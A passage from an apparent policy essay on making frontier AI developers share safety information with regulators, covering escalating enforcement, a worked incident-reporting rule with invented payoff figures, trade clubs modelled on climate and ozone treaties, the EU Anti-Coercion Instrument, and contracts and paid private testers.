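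Supporters of binding rules can reasonably argue that the rules are worth losing voluntary cooperation. The next serious accident may well happen at a company that never cooperated voluntarily, and a company that does cooperate can stop just when the regulator needs it most. The Commission got answers on safety from every company once it could demand them.

People who favour voluntary exchange reply that regulators can demand only the information they know to ask for. An employee who trusts an official may mention a strange test result that no questionnaire would have covered. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Wilkinson and colleagues want developers to expand trusted channels for sharing this data with governments to prepare for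 a crisis, but they don't compare how much information voluntary sharing and mandatory disclosure produce.

The case for requiring disclosure is strongest for facts that an inspector can check, such as whether logs exist. Voluntary exchange works better for hunches and early warnings. No study has measured this difference for AI. To encourage voluntary exchange, a law can bar officials from using what employees say in informal briefings as evidence of a breach. The ban would be hard to enforce, because an official can't forget a briefing when deciding what to inspect next.

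### Escalating in published steps

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes how a regulator can combine persuasion and punishment. It presents enforcement as a pyramid with persuasion at the bottom, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally suspension or loss of a licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate and moves back down when the company cooperates again. A company that knows about the severe penalties has more reason to listen to persuasion.

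In the earlier model, this keeps p₁ low for a company that cooperates and raises p₀ for one that doesn't. It also avoids an opening threat, which reduced goodwill in the trust experiments. The AI Act already provides most of the steps, from informal talks to removal from the market, and the Commission could publish a timetable for them. For example, an incomplete answer might lead to a second request after 20 working days and an evaluation after 40, while a full answer at any point would end the process.

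Australia's tax office adopted a version of the pyramid in the late 1990s. Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that compliance in Australian nursing homes improved after inspections by teams that criticised violations but treated staff with respect, and worsened after inspections by teams that stigmatised staff. This finding supports treating companies respectfully more than it supports the pyramid itself.

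Escalation fails if the regulator can't carry out the next step. The AI Office's small evaluation unit would struggle to examine several uncooperative developers at once. The final step, removing a model from the market, may not be credible either, because losing a popular model would hurt thousands of European businesses. An intermediate penalty, such as a daily fine or a ban on releasing the next version, would be more credible. Publishing the steps also lets the company's home government see a fine coming and gives it time to threaten tariffs.

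Close cooperation can also lead to capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they regulate. The risk is high in AI because a few officials deal repeatedly with a few developers, which hire people with the same skills as those officials. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups access to the regulator's information and letting them bring a case when the regulator refuses to. In AI, this access would conflict with the confidentiality that makes companies willing to report. A compromise would be to let one vetted outside group review every decision not to escalate, and to make officials wait before joining a company they supervised.

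### A reporting rule, drafted twice

Suppose a government drafts an incident-reporting rule for frontier developers. The first draft requires developers to give the enforcement department a full account of an incident and its causes within 24 hours. The department can publish the account and use it to fine the developer for poor safeguards. The draft doesn't require developers to keep logs, and it sets no penalty for failing to report.

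The second draft asks for a brief notice of an incident within 72 hours and a full report a month later. A separate body receives both and keeps them confidential. The authority can't use them to fine the developer for the incident, but it can fine a developer for hiding an incident. Developers must keep logs that inspectors can check, and employees can report concerns safely.

The table applies the cooperation inequality, B − K + W ≥ (p₁ − p₀)L, with invented numbers.

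| Term | First draft | Second draft | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, benefit of reporting | 1 | 1 | None |
| K, burden of reporting | 3 | 1 | Short first notice and confidentiality |
| W, loss from withholding | 1 | 4 | Fine of 10 for hiding an incident, with a 30 per cent chance of discovery |
| p₁, chance of a sanction after reporting | 0.4 | 0.1 | The authority can't use the report |
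| p₀, chance of a sanction after withholding | 0.1 | 0.3 | Logs, inspections and protected employees |
| L, sanction for poor safeguards | 20 | 20 | None |

Under the first draft, the left side is −1 and the right side is 6, so the developer stays silent. Under the second, the left side is 4 and the right side is −4, so the developer reports.

Adding only the safe harbour to the first draft would not have been enough to make the developer report. The right side would fall to 0, but the left side would still be −1 because writing a full account in 24 hours is expensive. If the government also shortened the first notice, the left side would rise to 1 and the developer would report. But no safe harbour covers future laws, so the developer would still not report if it expected doing so to bring new regulation costing it more than 1. Under the complete second draft, that threshold would rise to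 8.

The second draft also gives developers less reason to prevent incidents, because an incident costs a developer that reports it only 2, whereas under the first draft it costs a silent developer 3 on average. Following Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, the government could add a fixed charge of 3 for each reported incident. An incident would then cost the developer 5 if it reported and 10 if it stayed silent, so it would have more reason to both prevent and report incidents.

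This depends on inspectors finding what companies hide. If the new logs and inspections left the chance of discovery at 10 per cent, the developer would lose only 4 by staying silent, and the charge of 3 would be enough to stop it from reporting.

### Tying duties to the market

A safe harbour won't persuade a company to stay if it is leaving to avoid costs. The remedy is to attach duties to something the company doesn't want to give up, usually its customers, as the EU's AI Act does. Australia's new charge on digital platforms goes further, because a platform can't avoid it by removing news.

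Duties that apply to models on the market do not cover models that a developer uses only internally. A law could instead place the duties on the company, so that any developer selling even one model in the EU must report serious incidents involving any of its powerful models. A developer could then avoid reporting only by leaving the EU market.

But such a rule would reach deep into activities abroad, which is what angered foreign governments about the EU's carbon rule for airlines. Requiring reports about models used in San Francisco would probably cause less anger than requiring European approval to use them. Even a well-drafted market rule gives the EU little leverage over a developer that earns almost nothing there and lets anyone download its models.

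### Acting as a club

Governments can make leaving more costly by adopting the same rule together. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, modelled how this could work for carbon emissions. Members of his club must charge at least an agreed price per tonne of carbon dioxide, and they put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

In one example, the carbon price is $25 a tonne, other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to. The figures are annual gains compared with a world in which no country tries to cut emissions.

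| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4 per cent | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

The tariff makes joining the club clearly the better choice for the United States, which would otherwise do better by letting others cut emissions. Much of the gain from joining comes from the tariffs the United States would impose on countries still outside the club, so the gain would shrink as more of them joined.

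Nordhaus tested four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates in a model of 15 regions. No region joined the climate club without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 2 per cent tariff was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff, because the cost of cutting emissions had risen far more than the penalty for staying out. Similarly, an AI club might persuade countries to adopt incident reporting but not to accept a rule that delayed new models by a year.

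Nordhaus's model assumes that trade law permits the tariff and forbids retaliation. The disputes over digital rules suggest that the United States would not accept those terms. Nordhaus offers the model as an extended example, not a specific treaty proposal, and warns about the danger to the world trading system.

The theory also requires that members can exclude outsiders without doing themselves much harm, which is difficult with AI. A European club that refused American models would deprive its own companies of most of the best systems. It could instead put tariffs on other American goods, or share its test results only with members. Restricting test results would do members little harm, but it would leave regulators outside the club knowing less.

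The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade measures of this kind. According to the UN Environment Programme, its *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from non-members starting on 1 January 1990, and the original treaty also planned a ban on products containing them. The treaty took effect in 1989, and every country had ratified it by 2009, according to the World Trade Organization.

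The trade bans probably helped, but so did a fund that members set up to pay developing countries' costs, and the substitutes that chemical companies developed. The bans had two aims: to attract members and to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Brack, who has written about the treaty's trade rules, says the negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

Clubs can also become rival blocs. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and that many developing countries care more about access to AI than about writing their own rules. If a strict club closed its market, a rival could attract those countries by offering models with fewer conditions.

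The Montreal Protocol exempted a non-member from its trade restrictions if the country submitted data and proved to be meeting the treaty's limits, Brack explains. An AI club could similarly admit products from any country whose developers met its standards, so that no government had to choose a side. But Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that China could accept checks that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, so an AI exemption might have to rely on weaker evidence.

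### Deterring retaliation

A government can also avoid a dispute by giving way, but this can reward threats. Canada dropped its digital tax and still faced higher tariffs soon afterwards. Regulators need to correct bad rules even when the complaint comes with a threat. They can make corrections at reviews scheduled in advance and make every change available to all companies. They can also make compliance cheaper without narrowing what the law requires, which concedes less to a company that wants to defeat the law.

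The alternative is to penalize governments or companies that make such threats. The EU created its Anti-Coercion Instrument for this in 2023, two years after China retaliated economically against Lithuania over its relations with Taiwan, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*. The instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675*, defines coercion as a foreign government applying or threatening measures that affect trade or investment to change a decision by the EU or a member state.

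| Step | Who decides | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | Commission | 4 months |
| Decide whether it is coercion | Council, by qualified majority | 10 weeks |
| Hold talks and assess whether countermeasures are needed | Commission | 6 months |
| Adopt countermeasures and let them take effect | Commission, with a committee of member states | 3 months after adoption |

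The EU would take more than 15 months to impose countermeasures if every step took its full time, though it can move faster. It can respond with tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on services, investment or intellectual property rights. The countermeasures may not exceed the harm to the EU.

As of November 2026, the EU had never used its anti-coercion instrument. The best opportunity came in January, when President Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland. Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) called this an exceptionally clear case of coercion and urged the EU to be ready to respond. Trump suspended the tariffs after four days, when he opened talks with the head of NATO, according to the French Sénat's *L’instrument anti-coercition, un bazooka commercial difficile à manier ?* (2026). The prospect of European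 countermeasures may have influenced him, but there is no way to tell.

GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper by Lukas Schaupp, attributes the lack of use to the voting rules. It lists 27 episodes of economic coercion against EU countries since 2016. The broadest episode affected seven countries, but a qualified majority requires at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population. The victims would therefore always have needed votes from unaffected countries, though these figures don't show that those countries would have refused.

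The paper proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states keep control over countermeasures. This would be awkward in a dispute over AI rules, because the Commission would fine a developer and then judge whether the American reaction to that fine was coercion. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argue in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the instrument is already powerful enough and that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. If they are right, a faster procedure would help only a little.

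The Commission nevertheless plans to propose a faster tool on 9 December 2026. It would let the EU block goods and services from its market, according to Bloomberg, as cited in the Global Times article *EU reportedly nears new trade tool to restrict market access*. France and Germany want the Commission to be able to use such a tool unless a qualified majority of member states votes against it, instead of needing a qualified majority in favour. The plan is mainly a response to China's trade surplus, so the EU may be slower to use the tool against the United States.

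The Anti-Coercion Instrument would cover a tariff meant to make the Commission drop a fine under the AI Act. It probably wouldn't apply if the American AI institute stopped sharing test results, because that would hardly affect trade or investment. It also wouldn't cover a developer's threat to leave the EU unless the developer's government was behind it. The instrument may therefore protect European exporters while doing little to keep information flowing to the AI Office. The EU would also have to choose its countermeasures carefully, because limits on American AI services could remove the models its regulators want to examine.

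### Depending less on the target

The last option is to need less from the target. This weakens the leverage motive, since a threat to withhold something works only if the regulator can't get it elsewhere. European researchers debated how to do this after the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to shut down two new models worldwide (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*).

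Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment on the scale of Airbus. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacks the necessary data centres and power stations, and that its best-known developer, Mistral, had fallen far behind.

To test other companies' models, a regulator's testing institute needs enough chips to run them, a secure place to keep them, and staff who know how to test them. This is less than it would need to train a rival model. The institute can then examine any model that a developer lets people download, without asking permission. But Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against relying on companies to keep releasing such models. For unreleased models, the institute would still need the developer's cooperation.

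Contracts could secure some of that cooperation. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with the best American models and argued for guaranteed access to them through contracts, linked to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. A government might offer a developer land and a fast grid connection. In return, government testers would receive every new model a month before release, and the developer would repay the benefits if it withheld one. This increases B, the benefit of cooperating, which the developer would lose by refusing.

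A contract wouldn't override American law, so an order like the one in June could still cut off access. A government may also hesitate to enforce the contract once its region relies on the data centre for jobs and tax revenue. If several countries are competing for a developer's investment, the developer could refuse the access clause and build elsewhere.

Governments could also license private testers, but how they pay them affects whether companies stay safe. Under one of two payment methods that Bova and colleagues compare in their model of private regulators, the government pays a tester only when it catches a company being unsafe. A good tester deters companies so well that it has nothing left to catch. It then loses its income and stops investing in good tests, and companies notice and become unsafe again.

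Under the second payment scheme, the government pays testers unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. Good testers can then earn a living even by testing companies that behave well. This scheme worked better in the model, although overly generous payments could lead testers to slow down companies whose products posed little risk. The government also needs enough expertise of its own to discover what testers miss.
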